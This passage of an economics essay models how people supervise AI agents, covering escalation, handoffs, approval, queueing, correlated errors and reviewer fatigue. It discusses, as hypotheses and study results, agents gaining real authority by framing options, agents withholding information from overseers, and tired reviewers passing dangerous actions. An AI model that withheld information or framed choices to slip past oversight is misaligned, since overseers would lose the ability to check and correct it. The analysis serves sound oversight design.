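span of control = 1/(1 − *F*(*a*))

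agents. The person still handles one problem per unit of time, as they would alone. The agents change only which problems those are.

A hierarchy of this kind can be valuable for two reasons. One is screening, in which the agents may remove problems that would have wasted the person's time. The other is integration, in which the person builds on an agent's partial work to solve a problem that neither could have solved alone.

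As an illustration, suppose the two difficulties are independent and every level is equally likely. The agent has knowledge (0.9, 0.5) and the person has (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the two numbers gives the share of problems each can solve, which is 45 percent for the agent and 48 percent for the person. Out of 100 problems:

| Who can solve it | Problems | Does the agent refer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Either one alone | 30 | No |
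| Only the agent | 15 | No |
| Only the person | 18 | Yes |
| Only the two together, using the agent's partial work | 9 | Yes |
| Nobody | 28 | Yes |

The agent refers 55 of the 100 problems, so the span of control is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The person can solve 48 percent of all the problems but only 18 of the 55 referrals, or 33 percent, because the agent has already solved 30 of the 48 problems that the person could have solved and only 15 of the 52 that they could not. If the person can build on the agent's partial work, they solve 27 of the 55, or 49 percent.

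This person should therefore help the agents only when the partial work comes with the referral. Even then, helping is just slightly better than ignoring the referrals and starting new problems. If poor handoffs caused one in ten of the nine joint solutions to fail, the success rate would fall below 48 percent and the person would again do better alone.

### What a handoff should contain

Suppose an agent preparing the customer export finds that two systems give different totals. After an hour it traces the difference to customers who closed their accounts and later came back, but it doesn't know how the sales office counts them. If it reports only the mismatch, the programmer has to repeat the technical investigation, which the agent does better. If it also reports the cause, a way to check it, and the remaining choice, the programmer can answer using knowledge the agent lacks.

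A good handoff therefore separates what the agent has established from what is still open. A list of failed attempts is less useful, although it may keep the person from repeating them. Ide and Talamàs quote a March 2026 interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao said that AI tools had been very bad at making partial progress. Newer systems may do better, but in the model an agent can get much better at solving whole problems and still hand over nothing useful when it fails.

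Poor handoffs also affect what supervisors need to know. Supervisors who can build on the agent's work don't need the technical knowledge it already has. Otherwise, they must solve each referred problem from start to finish, so they may still benefit from studying things the agent knows better.

Referrals can be worthwhile even without partial work if they are quick enough. In the example, each must take less than about two thirds as long as a new problem. Garicano's hierarchy relies on the same time saving.

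Working alongside the agent on every problem is a worse use of the programmer's time than waiting for referrals, because both then work on the 45 in 100 problems the agent could have finished alone. Even with perfect integration, the programmer adds only 27 solutions per 100 problems they work on, compared with 49 if they wait for referrals. In Ide and Talamàs's model, a person should always wait for the agent to fail, because agents know when they have failed.

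### When a better agent makes referrals worth more

If the agent in the example improves where it is already strong, from 0.9 to 1.0, it solves five more problems alone. The person could not have solved any of these, so the person's success rate on the remaining referrals rises from 33 to 36 percent without partial work and from 49 to 60 percent with it. The increase is larger with partial work because the agent can also contribute its half of the solution more often.

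Improving the agent where it is weak has a less certain effect. If its second number rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the agent solves nine more problems, six that the person used to solve after a referral and three that the person could not solve alone. The success rate falls to 26 percent without partial work and 39 percent with it.

A better agent can instead make an hour of a person's time worth more, because they spend less of it on problems they can't solve. Suppose agents refer 60 of 100 problems to a person who can solve 20 of them, and that nobody can use partial work. A new version of the agent then solves 9 of those 20, along with 22 of the 40 that neither the old agent nor the person could solve. The person now receives 29 referrals and can solve 11, so their success rate rises from 33 to 38 percent even though they can help with fewer problems.

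Ide and Talamàs prove that this can happen only if integration is imperfect. If people can always build on the agent's partial work, every problem the agent newly masters in its weak dimension is one a person would have helped to solve, so the remaining referrals become less worthwhile. Even with no integration, whether it happens depends on where problems cluster, and it never happens with the evenly spread difficulties of the first example.

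The result matters for tests of whether people still add anything. A common method compares the score of a person and an AI together with the score of the AI alone. In the example with 60 referrals, that gap falls from 20 points to 11, which suggests that people matter less. But the person sees only what the agent could not solve, so the better measure is

value of a referral = (joint score − agent's score)/(1 − agent's score).

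This rises from 20/60 to 11/29. Anyone deciding whether to keep a supervisor should therefore look at how often they solve the problems that reach them.

### Agents that are confidently wrong

The models discussed so far assume that the agent knows when it has failed. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that a fixed share of AI output is wrong and looks no different from the rest. Only someone who knows the subject can spot the errors, so the firm has a person check everything the AI produces.

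In their main case AI takes over the easiest share *r* of the workers' tasks. Checking a result takes *v* units of a worker's time, a share *m* of the results are mistaken, and fixing each mistake takes *f* units. The firm then needs

(1 − *r*) + *r*(*v* + *mf*)

units of worker time for each task, compared with one unit before. While the AI covers only tasks that the firm's workers already understand, it saves time whenever *v* + *mf* is less than 1. Beyond that, the firm also has to hire more knowledgeable workers, because nobody can check work they don't understand.

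The next table applies Xu and colleagues' formulas to one set of costs from their illustrations: 0.4 units for a check, 0.8 for a repair and 0.5 for consulting an expert. It adds an error rate of 20 percent. In each row, the firm is assumed to choose its workers' knowledge to minimize cost.

| Tasks given to AI | Workers per 100 tasks | Tasks each worker understands | Experts per 100 tasks | Workers per expert |
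|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 41% | 30 | 3.4 |
| 40% | 82 | 49% | 25 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 74 | 60% | 20 | 3.7 |
| 80% | 65 | 80% | 10 | 6.5 |

The firm ends up with fewer workers, each of whom knows more. Knowledgeable workers cost more, but the firm now needs fewer of them, and they take fewer questions to the experts. A lower error rate can also raise the level of knowledge the firm wants its workers to have, because fewer repairs mean fewer people to pay.

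The span of control first falls slightly and then rises. At first AI mainly reduces the number of workers, while the experts get nearly as many questions as before. Later the workers must know so much to check the AI that they rarely need an expert. A firm that cuts its senior staff as soon as it adopts AI may therefore run short of people to handle exceptions.

The result changes if the firm uses AI differently. Xu and colleagues also consider AI that helps workers attempt harder tasks, answers workers' questions in place of an expert, or helps experts answer faster. In all three cases, the firm hires less knowledgeable workers. When workers use AI for tasks they don't understand, they cannot check the output, so experts have to. If an expert needs 0.8 units of time to answer a question directly and 0.3 to check an AI answer, the AI saves time only when fewer than 62.5 percent of its answers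 are wrong. Less knowledgeable workers also need help more often, which can use up the time experts save until the AI becomes good enough.

A firm that checks every task is no longer managing by exception. In the earlier example of Garicano's identity, one person served 50 agents that each finished one task an hour and escalated one in five. If that person must also spend three minutes checking each task that wasn't escalated, each agent takes up 3.6 minutes an hour instead of 1.2, with most of that time spent on the added checks. The person can then oversee only about 17 agents.

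Xu and colleagues are probably too optimistic about these checks. They assume that a check catches every mistake, which is doubtful given what is known about human reviewers. In their main model, they also assume that experts know everything, so somebody in the firm can always judge what the AI has done.

### When the agent knows more than its supervisor

If an agent can solve everything its supervisor can, and more, then the supervisor can't solve any problem the agent can't, and escalating one wastes the supervisor's time. In the 2025 model, the earnings formula turns negative when *s* is smaller than *a*, so no firm would employ the supervisor to help agents. The two should swap roles, so that the person solves the problems they can and asks the agent about the rest.

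Garicano (2025) states in a slide from *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* that "hierarchies reflect knowledge, not power". He also considers a case where computing power exceeds the work available for it. In that case, if autonomous AI surpasses nearly everybody, people contribute nothing to production. If AI may only advise, everyone produces about the same and wages move closer together.

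An agent can still need to ask a less skilled person for a preference or permission. In the two-dimensional model, the agent may have caught up with that person in technical skill but not in knowing what the work is for. It should then stop referring technical problems to them and ask only about preferences. Permission is a separate matter, because it depends on who has the right to decide.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A supervisor can always overrule a subordinate, but an uninformed supervisor approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because their own choice might be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the decision still needs the supervisor's approval.

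In the model, a supervisor and a subordinate look for the best of several projects, some of them harmful. The supervisor learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. The supervisor's favorite project is worth *B* to them. The subordinate's favorite is worth only α*B* to the supervisor on average, so α measures how well their interests agree. Leaving out the cost of learning, the supervisor can expect

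*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* with the final say, and

*e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB* if the subordinate has it.

The difference is *Ee*(1 − α)*B*. The final say is worth something only when the supervisor and subordinate both know the facts and want different things. Suppose the subordinate is informed 90 percent of the time and α is 0.8. The final say is then worth 9 percent of *B* to a supervisor who is informed half the time, and less than half a percent of *B* to one who is informed 2 percent of the time.

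Supervisors gain less from learning the facts when the subordinate is more capable and more trustworthy, because the benefit of a little more effort is (1 − α*e*)*B*. If the subordinate is informed half the time and α is 0.8, the benefit is 0.6*B*. If both numbers rise to 0.95, it is about 0.1*B*. A sensible supervisor of a very good agent will therefore stop studying its proposals, and real authority will pass to the agent without anyone deciding that it should. Aghion and Tirole add that a wide span of control and urgent decisions have the same effect, because both leave less time to investigate.

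An agent can gain influence before it proposes anything. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that an AI system that sets out the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the right to sign off. If the coding agent asks, "Delete the table now or after tonight's backup?", the programmer may pick one without considering whether to keep the table.

### Should the less knowledgeable person still decide?

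One argument against requiring a supervisor's approval is that it takes up the supervisor's time. If they approve everything, the requirement delays the work without improving it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) also warns that a checkpoint may become ceremonial and leave a person responsible for outcomes they could not really control. It considers approval meaningful if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it to someone else. Explanations and confidence scores are not enough by themselves.

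A supervisor who intervenes may make matters worse. If an agent is right in 95 of 100 decisions and the supervisor overrules ten of them, including three of the agent's five mistakes, the supervisor corrects at most three errors and creates seven. A veto helps only when the supervisor is right more often than the agent in the cases where they disagree, which is much harder than being right most of the time.

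Aghion and Tirole also give reasons to delegate based on the subordinate's motives. People put more effort into learning about a decision when nobody can overrule them, and they may accept lower pay for control over things they care about. These reasons are weaker for an AI agent, which needs no persuading to take the job and whose effort does not obviously depend on who has the final say. An operator can usually make it search longer by changing an instruction or a budget.

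The case for keeping the person rests mainly on the possibility that the agent's interests differ from theirs. An agent may know far more than the programmer about databases and still give too much weight to finishing its task, or too little to a customer's complaint a year later. Greater skill does not remove that difference and may make it more harmful. Aghion and Tirole conclude that supervisors should keep the decisions that matter most to them and those on which they have least reason to trust a subordinate's preferences. In their example, divisional managers in large firms often control purchasing and manufacturing, while headquarters decides on advertising and long-term investment, where a division's choice can hurt the rest of the company.

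Keeping authority can also make it harder for a supervisor to learn the facts. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from the supervisor's may withhold information, because an informed supervisor is more likely to overrule them. A subordinate who can't be overruled doesn't have this reason to withhold it. If AI agents behave this way, a supervisor would get the least information from the agents that most need supervision. The economics doesn't imply that software has private interests, so whether agents do behave this way has to be tested.

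An uninformed supervisor still has one useful power, which Aghion and Tirole describe in a footnote. If one of the possible projects would do serious damage, and the subordinate can prove that a proposal is not that project, the supervisor can refuse to approve anything without the proof. The programmer can require a log showing that no program has read the old table for 90 days, along with a copy of the data that they have successfully restored. Their authority then rests on setting a standard of evidence and checking that the agent has met it, which takes much less knowledge than deciding whether the table is useful. This works only if the programmer can verify the evidence independently, because they don't know enough to judge the agent's explanation, however persuasive it is.

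In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans study an organization that can give a decision either to a person or to an AI whose choices agree better with the organization's goals. The organization may still prefer the person, because someone who gets to decide has more reason to learn about the options. It may even invest less in making the AI reliable, accepting some worse decisions to keep the person informed.

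Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, raises a longer-term version of this problem. Junior employees have traditionally done menial work in exchange for training, and AI can now do that work. Drawing on work with Luis Rayo, he suggests that apprenticeships are secure only if an expert with AI is worth more than about 2.7 times the AI alone. Below that ratio, training gets shorter and may collapse. There could then be powerful AI systems and too few people able to direct, evaluate and override them. But this mainly supports training people, which an organization can do with practice cases or past decisions, without letting trainees make the final decision on live cases.

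On balance, the models support keeping a less knowledgeable person in charge only of decisions where a mistake would be serious and the person can either learn the relevant facts or demand proof of them. For other decisions, prior approval is mostly a formality. Aghion and Tirole describe an intermediate arrangement in which the subordinate acts first and the supervisor steps in afterward only if the loss is larger than the cost of reversing the decision. This suits a supervisor who knows less than the agent, because results are often easier to judge than proposals. It also gives operators a reason to make actions reversible. If the programmer keeps a working copy of the old table for a month, agents can delete the original without asking, and anyone who misses the data has that month to ask for it back.

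## Models of when an agent should ask a busy person

An agent that is unsure how to continue can guess or ask. If it considers only its own task, it should ask when the time it expects to lose by guessing exceeds the time lost by interrupting. Suppose an agent building an invoice page doesn't know whether to round the tax on each item or only on the total. Its best guess has a 25 percent chance of being wrong, and a wrong guess would take 40 minutes to repair, so the expected loss is 10 minutes. If a question takes 5 minutes of the programmer's time, the agent should ask. With these times, it should ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess exceeds 5/40, or 12.5 percent.

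The rule goes back at least to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), which describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program. LookOut estimated from the text of a message how likely the reader was to want to schedule a meeting. It then took the option with the highest expected value, which meant doing nothing when the probability was low, asking the reader when it was middling, and opening the calendar when it was high. Horvitz let the thresholds vary with the reader's attention, since an unwanted interruption is more disruptive when someone is absorbed in other work. If the programmer is in the middle of something difficult and a question would take 15 minutes of their time, the agent on the invoice page should guess unless its doubt exceeds 37.5 percent.

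The rule assumes that an agent can judge its own uncertainty, and only tests can show whether it can. It also assumes that the agent can tell from its own situation how disruptive an interruption would be.

### When several agents share one person

Suppose two other agents are already waiting for the programmer, and delaying either by a minute is as bad as losing a minute of the programmer's time. Answering the tax question first now takes up 15 minutes in total, 5 for the programmer and 5 for each waiting agent. That is more than the expected loss of 10 minutes from guessing, so the agent should guess, even though its own task hasn't changed. Answering the tax question last would only delay whoever asks next.

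Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, object that research on when an AI system should hand a case to a person usually gives each request a fixed price. In their model, the system escalates a case when

expected loss from automating it ≥ direct cost of a review + Δ*V*,

where Δ*V* is the extra future cost of having one more case in the queue. Economists call this a shadow price, because it is a real cost that appears on nobody's bill. Wang and Rachev show that it rises as the queue gets longer, so a busy system should escalate only the riskier cases and handle some that it would have escalated on a quiet day.

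### Searching, asking or carrying on

An agent that lacks information may also be able to find it without asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a purchasing manager with several agents, each handling one purchase. Each agent does not know a requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, that may appear in the records of earlier orders.

In each period, an agent can search the records once or do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing requirement, such as comparing prices. It can also submit a question. In each period, the manager is available with probability *a* and answers at most one question. After asking, the agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. The task is complete when the work is done and the requirement is known.

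Each period that a task remains unfinished adds a penalty *w*, which is higher for urgent tasks. Each search adds *c*, each submitted question adds κ for the interruption, and each answer adds η for the manager's time. The aim is to minimize the total penalty across all tasks.

Searching becomes less promising with every failure, because each one makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer. Let *p* be the probability that they do, and let α be the probability that one search finds an answer that is there. After *k* failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

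*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)ᵏ].

Wang and colleagues give an example with *p* = 0.6, α = 0.5, *a* = 0.5, *w* = η = 1 and *c* = 0.1. The agent has finished its other work and can only search or wait. How long it should search before asking depends on the interruption fee:

| Interruption fee κ | Failed searches before asking | Chance that one more search would succeed |
|---|---|---|
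| Up to 1.5 | 0 | 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 21% |
| 8 | 3 | 8% |
| 60 | 6 | 1% |

A fee of 8 makes an interruption as costly as eight periods of delay, so the agent keeps searching even when success is unlikely.

Once it has asked, the fee is spent and no longer matters. Another search is then worthwhile while the manager is away if

*q*(*k*)(η + *w*/*a*) > *c*.

In the example, finding the answer after asking saves 1 unit of the manager's time and an expected wait of 2 periods, so the agent should keep searching until five searches have failed. If the fee is low, it should ask immediately and search while it waits. If the fee is 60, it should make six searches before asking, one more than is worthwhile after asking, because the agent avoids the fee only if it finds the answer before it asks.

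### Why an agent with other work should often ask sooner

An agent with plenty of other work might seem to have less reason to bother anyone. The model often gives the opposite result. Take an agent for which one search settles whether the records contain the answer, and set *p* = *a* = 0.5, *w* = κ = η = 1 and *c* = 0.1. The expected costs are:

| Work left that doesn't need the answer | Search first | Ask first |
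|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no work left loses little by searching first, and if the search succeeds, it avoids the interruption fee. If the agent still has work, searching takes up a period it could have spent on that work, whereas it can keep working while it waits for the manager's answer. When the agent asks first, the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50 to 75 percent, but the total cost still falls.

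The result also depends on letting the agent withdraw its question. If the software stopped agents from searching once they had asked, the agent with one unit of work would do better to search first, and the cost would be 3.60. Allowing withdrawal lowers the cost to 3.55, but the manager answers more questions. The number of questions is therefore an unreliable measure of how well the system runs, just as the escalation rate was in Garicano's model. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, adding a unit of work increased the expected number of answers in at least 88 percent of the settings they examined.

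The programmer's agents could use the same approach. The agent writing the customer export could have asked about closed accounts at the start and built everything else while it waited. Instead, it stopped shortly after ten with nothing left to do.

### Why no score can rank the questions

A simple way to share the manager would be to give each question a score based on its urgency and the chance of finding the answer elsewhere, and answer the highest first. Wang and colleagues prove that no score calculated from one task at a time can always put the best question first. Their example has three tasks:

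| Task | Cost of a period's delay | Chance that the records contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The manager is always available, no other work remains, and one search settles whether the records contain the answer. While the manager answers one question, the other agents can search. The total expected cost depends on which question comes first:

| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first |
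|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only A and B waiting, answering A first leaves B waiting for a second period 90 percent of the time, at an expected cost of 0.9. Answering B first leaves A waiting 25 percent of the time, but A's delay costs four times as much, so the expected cost is 1. Fees narrow the gap slightly, but A still goes first.

Task C can get its answer only from the manager. It has to wait if A or B still needs the manager after the first period. The chance of that is 90 percent if A goes first, which adds 0.45 to the cost, and 25 percent if B goes first, which adds 0.125. The difference is enough to put B ahead of A. A fixed score can't give the right order both with and without C, because it always ranks A and B the same way.

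The wrong order costs less than 1 percent extra in the first case and about 4 percent in the second, so a simple ranking can still be a reasonable approximation. Wang and colleagues propose a better one. They calculate the lowest possible cost of each task with its own manager, and then of each pair of tasks sharing one. The difference is the price that the two tasks pay for sharing:

Δᵢⱼ = *V*ᵢⱼ − *V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ.

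Suppose two agents can do nothing until they get an answer, each period of delay causes a loss of 4 for one task and 1 for the other, and the manager is available half the time. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, which adds a loss of 2. Adding these extra losses for all pairs of tasks to the losses for the separate tasks gives an estimate of the total future loss. Each period, a central program picks the combination of searches, work and questions with the lowest estimated loss.

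In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, this pairwise policy cost on average 0.07 percent more than the best possible policy, and 1.87 percent more in the worst case. Its cost was 18 percent lower than that of always asking the most urgent question without searching, 29 percent lower than that of searching once and then asking, and 31 percent lower than that of asking in random order.

Most of that saving comes from weighing searching, working and asking well for each task, not from coordinating the agents. A policy that did this but ignored how tasks delay one another had an average cost only 1.24 percent above the lowest possible. The pairwise policy's advantage over it grew from about 2 percent with four tasks to 12 percent with 48, so the pairwise calculation is probably unnecessary for a programmer with five agents but more useful for someone with dozens.

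Wang and colleagues also had agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol carry out purchasing tasks, with a script in place of the manager. The pairwise policy helped most when searching was expensive and the manager was available a quarter of the time. In that case it cost 11 percent less on average than a policy that ignored the other tasks, although results varied widely over ten trials. When searching was expensive but the manager was always available, the two policies cost the same.

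The model assumes that every answer and every successful search result is correct. That assumption fails when a hurried manager misreads a question and gives a wrong answer, which causes rework later. In the model, agents also never proceed on a guess, so it omits the choice at the center of the one-case rule. Allowing guesses would probably reduce questions about requirements that are easy to correct.

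### What random arrivals do to the span of control

In the earlier example of Garicano's identity, one person could serve 50 agents because the agents asked ten questions an hour between them and each question took six minutes to answer, which exactly filled the person's time. But questions don't arrive evenly. If none comes for twenty minutes, the person can't use that time to answer later questions, and when four arrive together, three have to wait.

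Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to work that AI produces and people check:

average wait = [ρ/(1 − ρ)] × [(1 + *v*)/2] × average answer time.

Here ρ is the share of time the person is busy, and *v* is the variance of answer times divided by the square of their average. In the next table, *v* = 1 and agents start another task while they wait, so questions keep coming at the same rate.

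| Agents | Questions per hour | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 40 | 8 | 80% | 24 minutes |
| 45 | 9 | 90% | 54 minutes |
| 48 | 9.6 | 96% | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 50 | 10 | 100% | Grows without limit |

If agents stop while they wait, the queue can't grow indefinitely, because stopped agents ask no new questions. With 50 agents and the same randomness, a question would still wait about 29 minutes on average, and about five agents would be idle at any moment. So a span calculated from averages is an upper limit, and a workable span depends on how long a question can wait.

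Uneven answer times lengthen the wait. Suppose nine questions in ten take 2 minutes and the tenth takes 42. The average is still 6 minutes, but *v* rises to 4, and with 40 agents the average wait rises from 24 minutes to an hour. Management by exception may well produce this pattern, because the agents have already removed the easy cases and some of the remaining ones are very hard.

Bartolucci and Vivo point out that AI can reduce the average human time per task and still lengthen the queue. Suppose a team receives eight tasks an hour and each takes six minutes by hand. The average wait is 12 minutes. With AI, nine tasks in ten need only a 2-minute check, but the tenth contains an error and takes 32 minutes to check and repair. The average time per task falls from 6 minutes to 5, but the average wait rises from 12 minutes to 21.

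In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, checking one result delays everything behind it, so a reviewer with a backlog should let more low-risk work through unread and spend less time checking the rest. Reviewers would choose to do this even if they never got tired, because it limits the total loss.

When an agent needs permission, the wait can matter more than the average cost. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, compares the wait for a reviewer with the time available to undo the action. If a payment can be recalled within half an hour and the average question waits 54 minutes, reviewing the payment after it has gone out gives little protection. *SARC* concludes that operators cannot choose an escalation rule separately from the number of reviewers, because a stricter rule lengthens the queue.

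Agents wait less when they share reviewers. If two programmers each answer questions from 40 agents, the average wait is 24 minutes. If they take questions from a single queue of 80 agents, the wait falls to about 11 minutes, because neither is idle while the other has a backlog. This works for questions of skill, which either programmer may be able to answer, but not for questions about a preference that only one of them knows.

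### Agents that fail together

The queueing table assumes that one agent's question tells us nothing about whether another will ask. Agents running the same AI model are likely to have the same weaknesses. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this on forecasting questions. The errors of agents using the same model had a correlation *r* of 0.68, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated and 1 that they always erred together. The number of independent forecasters to which *n* agents are equivalent is

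*n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*],

so ten such agents were worth about 1.4. A simulated market of ten was right 68 percent of the time, while a single agent working alone was right 70 percent of the time.

Using different models reduced the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that different models make many of the same errors, especially if the models are large or come from the same company. These measurements compare answers to the same questions. Errors should be less correlated among agents working on different tasks, though the agents may still depend on the same code, documents and instructions.

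Suppose a change to a shared software library stops 40 agents at once, and each asks a question that takes six minutes to answer. Answering them all takes four hours, and the agents wait almost two hours on average. If this happens once a month, it adds only about 3 percent to the month's questions, so it is hard to predict these waits from the average load.

A common cause can also make the problem easier to solve, because a single answer may let all the agents continue if the software recognizes that the 40 questions are the same. Grouping questions before they reach the person could matter more than answering each one faster. Grouping doesn't help when the agents all make the same wrong guess and none of them asks. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that using several agents as a safeguard may fail because they can all go wrong on the same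 input.

Wang and Rachev study a related problem, in which an AI system becomes less reliable for a while, perhaps because the cases have changed. Each case is then riskier than its score indicates, so more cases need review. For example, suppose a system handles 100 cases an hour and staff can review 10. Normally six cases an hour need review, but during a bad spell 20 do. After eight hours, the backlog is 80 cases, which takes another 20 hours to clear once the rate returns to normal.

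In that example, if bad spells take up more than about 29 percent of the time, the average number of cases that need review exceeds ten an hour. No escalation rule can then both keep the queue finite and send people every case that needs review. The organization has to add reviewers, accept fewer cases, or tolerate more risk. During shorter spells, Wang and Rachev recommend escalating more as long as the added risk outweighs the added congestion. They assume the system detects when its reliability has fallen, but in practice staff may find out only after several mistakes.

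### How many robots one person can run

Robotics researchers have measured the span of control directly, under the name fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work while its operator ignores it. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood relate the number of robots a person can run to two times:

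fan-out = activity time/interaction time.

Activity time is how long a robot makes progress after a command, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. An agent that asks one question every five hours and needs six minutes of the operator's time for each would have a fan-out of 50, which is also the result from Garicano's identity.

Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race to find targets in computer-simulated mazes, with prizes for the fastest. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured how many were active on average.

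| Robot's ability | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | Fan-out with 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a way around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

More capable robots and easier mazes both raised the span, as the equation predicts. Olsen and Wood could not measure interaction time directly, because the operator spends most of it thinking. They inferred it from the other two numbers and found that it was about the same for all three robots, which had the same controls.

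But the inferred effort per interaction didn't stay constant when Olsen and Wood changed the robots' speed. For the bouncing robots, it was about 39 percent higher when people ran 4.4 robots at once than when they ran 1.6. Olsen and Wood attribute the increase to keeping track of more robots and recalling each one's situation when switching between them. In Garicano's terms, the helping cost rises with the span. If every extra agent added six seconds to each six-minute answer, the span in the example would fall from 50 to about 32.

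The operators also stepped in earlier than they had to, because they could see a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to get around an obstacle. Neglect times measured without an operator were therefore too long. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates how long a robot can run alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In its study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out, and actual fan-out fell further below the robots' potential as the gap between the operator's estimate and the robots' ability grew. A coding agent that can work alone for six hours gives its programmer little extra capacity if the programmer checks on it every half hour.

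The mazes were a favorable test because the simulated robots never crashed and a stuck robot stopped. An AI agent that has misunderstood its task may be harder to notice, since it may look as busy as one that is doing well.

### A reviewer who gets tired

All these models assume that the person never tires. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who does. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules and a language model together give each action a risk score, and every action above a chosen threshold goes to the simulated reviewer.

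The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first *C* reviews, where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each review until it reaches 20 percent. With a capacity of 10, the chance reaches that minimum by the fiftieth review.

If the reviewer never tired, Turan's costs would favor escalating almost everything, because the risk scores cannot reliably separate safe actions from dangerous ones. With a tiring reviewer, some actions are better left alone:

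| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at that rate | Dangerous actions that pass if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Dangerous actions pass automatically if too few actions go to the reviewer, but too many harmless requests tire the reviewer, who then approves dangerous actions that come later. Even at the best review rate, a reviewer with a capacity of 10 lets more than half the dangerous actions through, so reducing the number of requests cannot replace better risk scores or more reviewers.

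Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to people, so the simulation cannot show which rate is best for real reviewers. To estimate how much reviewers agree about risk, Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. The roles agreed only moderately, with 87 actions labeled safe in the pragmatic role and 45 in the cautious one. Human raters might agree more or less than these roles did.

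The result also depends on the order in which the reviewer sees the requests. In this model, escalating more would never be harmful if a day's requests could be collected and the riskiest reviewed first. The less risky requests would come last, so they couldn't tire the reviewer before the riskier ones, and even an exhausted reviewer would stop one in five dangerous actions that would otherwise have passed. This isn't possible when agents need an immediate answer, but an operator could sort the requests that can wait until the evening.

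## What studies of human firms show

In Garicano's model, people at the bottom of a hierarchy solve more problems themselves when knowledge is easier to acquire, and ask for help more often when communication is easier. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with nurses and ambassadors. Nurses can now diagnose many complaints that used to require a physician. Ambassadors once decided matters of war and peace because consulting their governments was so hard, but now they rarely make major decisions.

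The researchers tested the prediction by combining two sources. In 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers at manufacturing firms without telling them that their answers would be scored. The managers said how much they could invest without asking headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. They also said whether workers set their own pace and divided up tasks, and how many people reported directly to the manager. A company that sells market data to computer firms supplied records of the software in use. About 1,000 firms in the United States and seven European countries appeared in both sources.

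Two of the technologies make knowledge easier to acquire. Company-wide planning software gives plant managers current figures on orders, stocks and machine failures, and design and manufacturing software helps production workers solve technical problems. Intranets make communication easier.

| Technology | Outcome | Prediction | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning software | Plant manager's autonomy | Higher | Higher |
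| Design and manufacturing software | Workers' autonomy | Higher | Higher |
| Design and manufacturing software | Plant manager's span of control | Wider | Wider |
| Intranet | Plant manager's autonomy | Lower | Lower |
| Intranet | Workers' autonomy | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant |
| Intranet | Plant manager's span of control | Unclear | No significant difference |

Plant managers had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in firms with planning software, and about 0.19 less in firms with an intranet. The two differences would roughly cancel out in a firm with both, which may be why the number of computers per worker had no clear relation to autonomy.

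The evidence shows the direction of these effects more clearly than their size. Bloom and colleagues calculate that if 60 percent more plants used design and manufacturing software, the average span of control would widen by only 0.4 percent. That increase would add few users, because few plants used such software to begin with. Still, nothing in the data resembles the worked example of Garicano's model, in which halving the learning cost nearly doubled the span.

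These opposite effects help rule out other explanations. If the technologies mattered mainly because they help plants coordinate, both planning software and intranets should give plant managers more autonomy. If they mattered because they let headquarters see what the plants are doing, both should give managers less. Automating routine tasks should leave workers with fewer decisions to make, but workers with design software had more.

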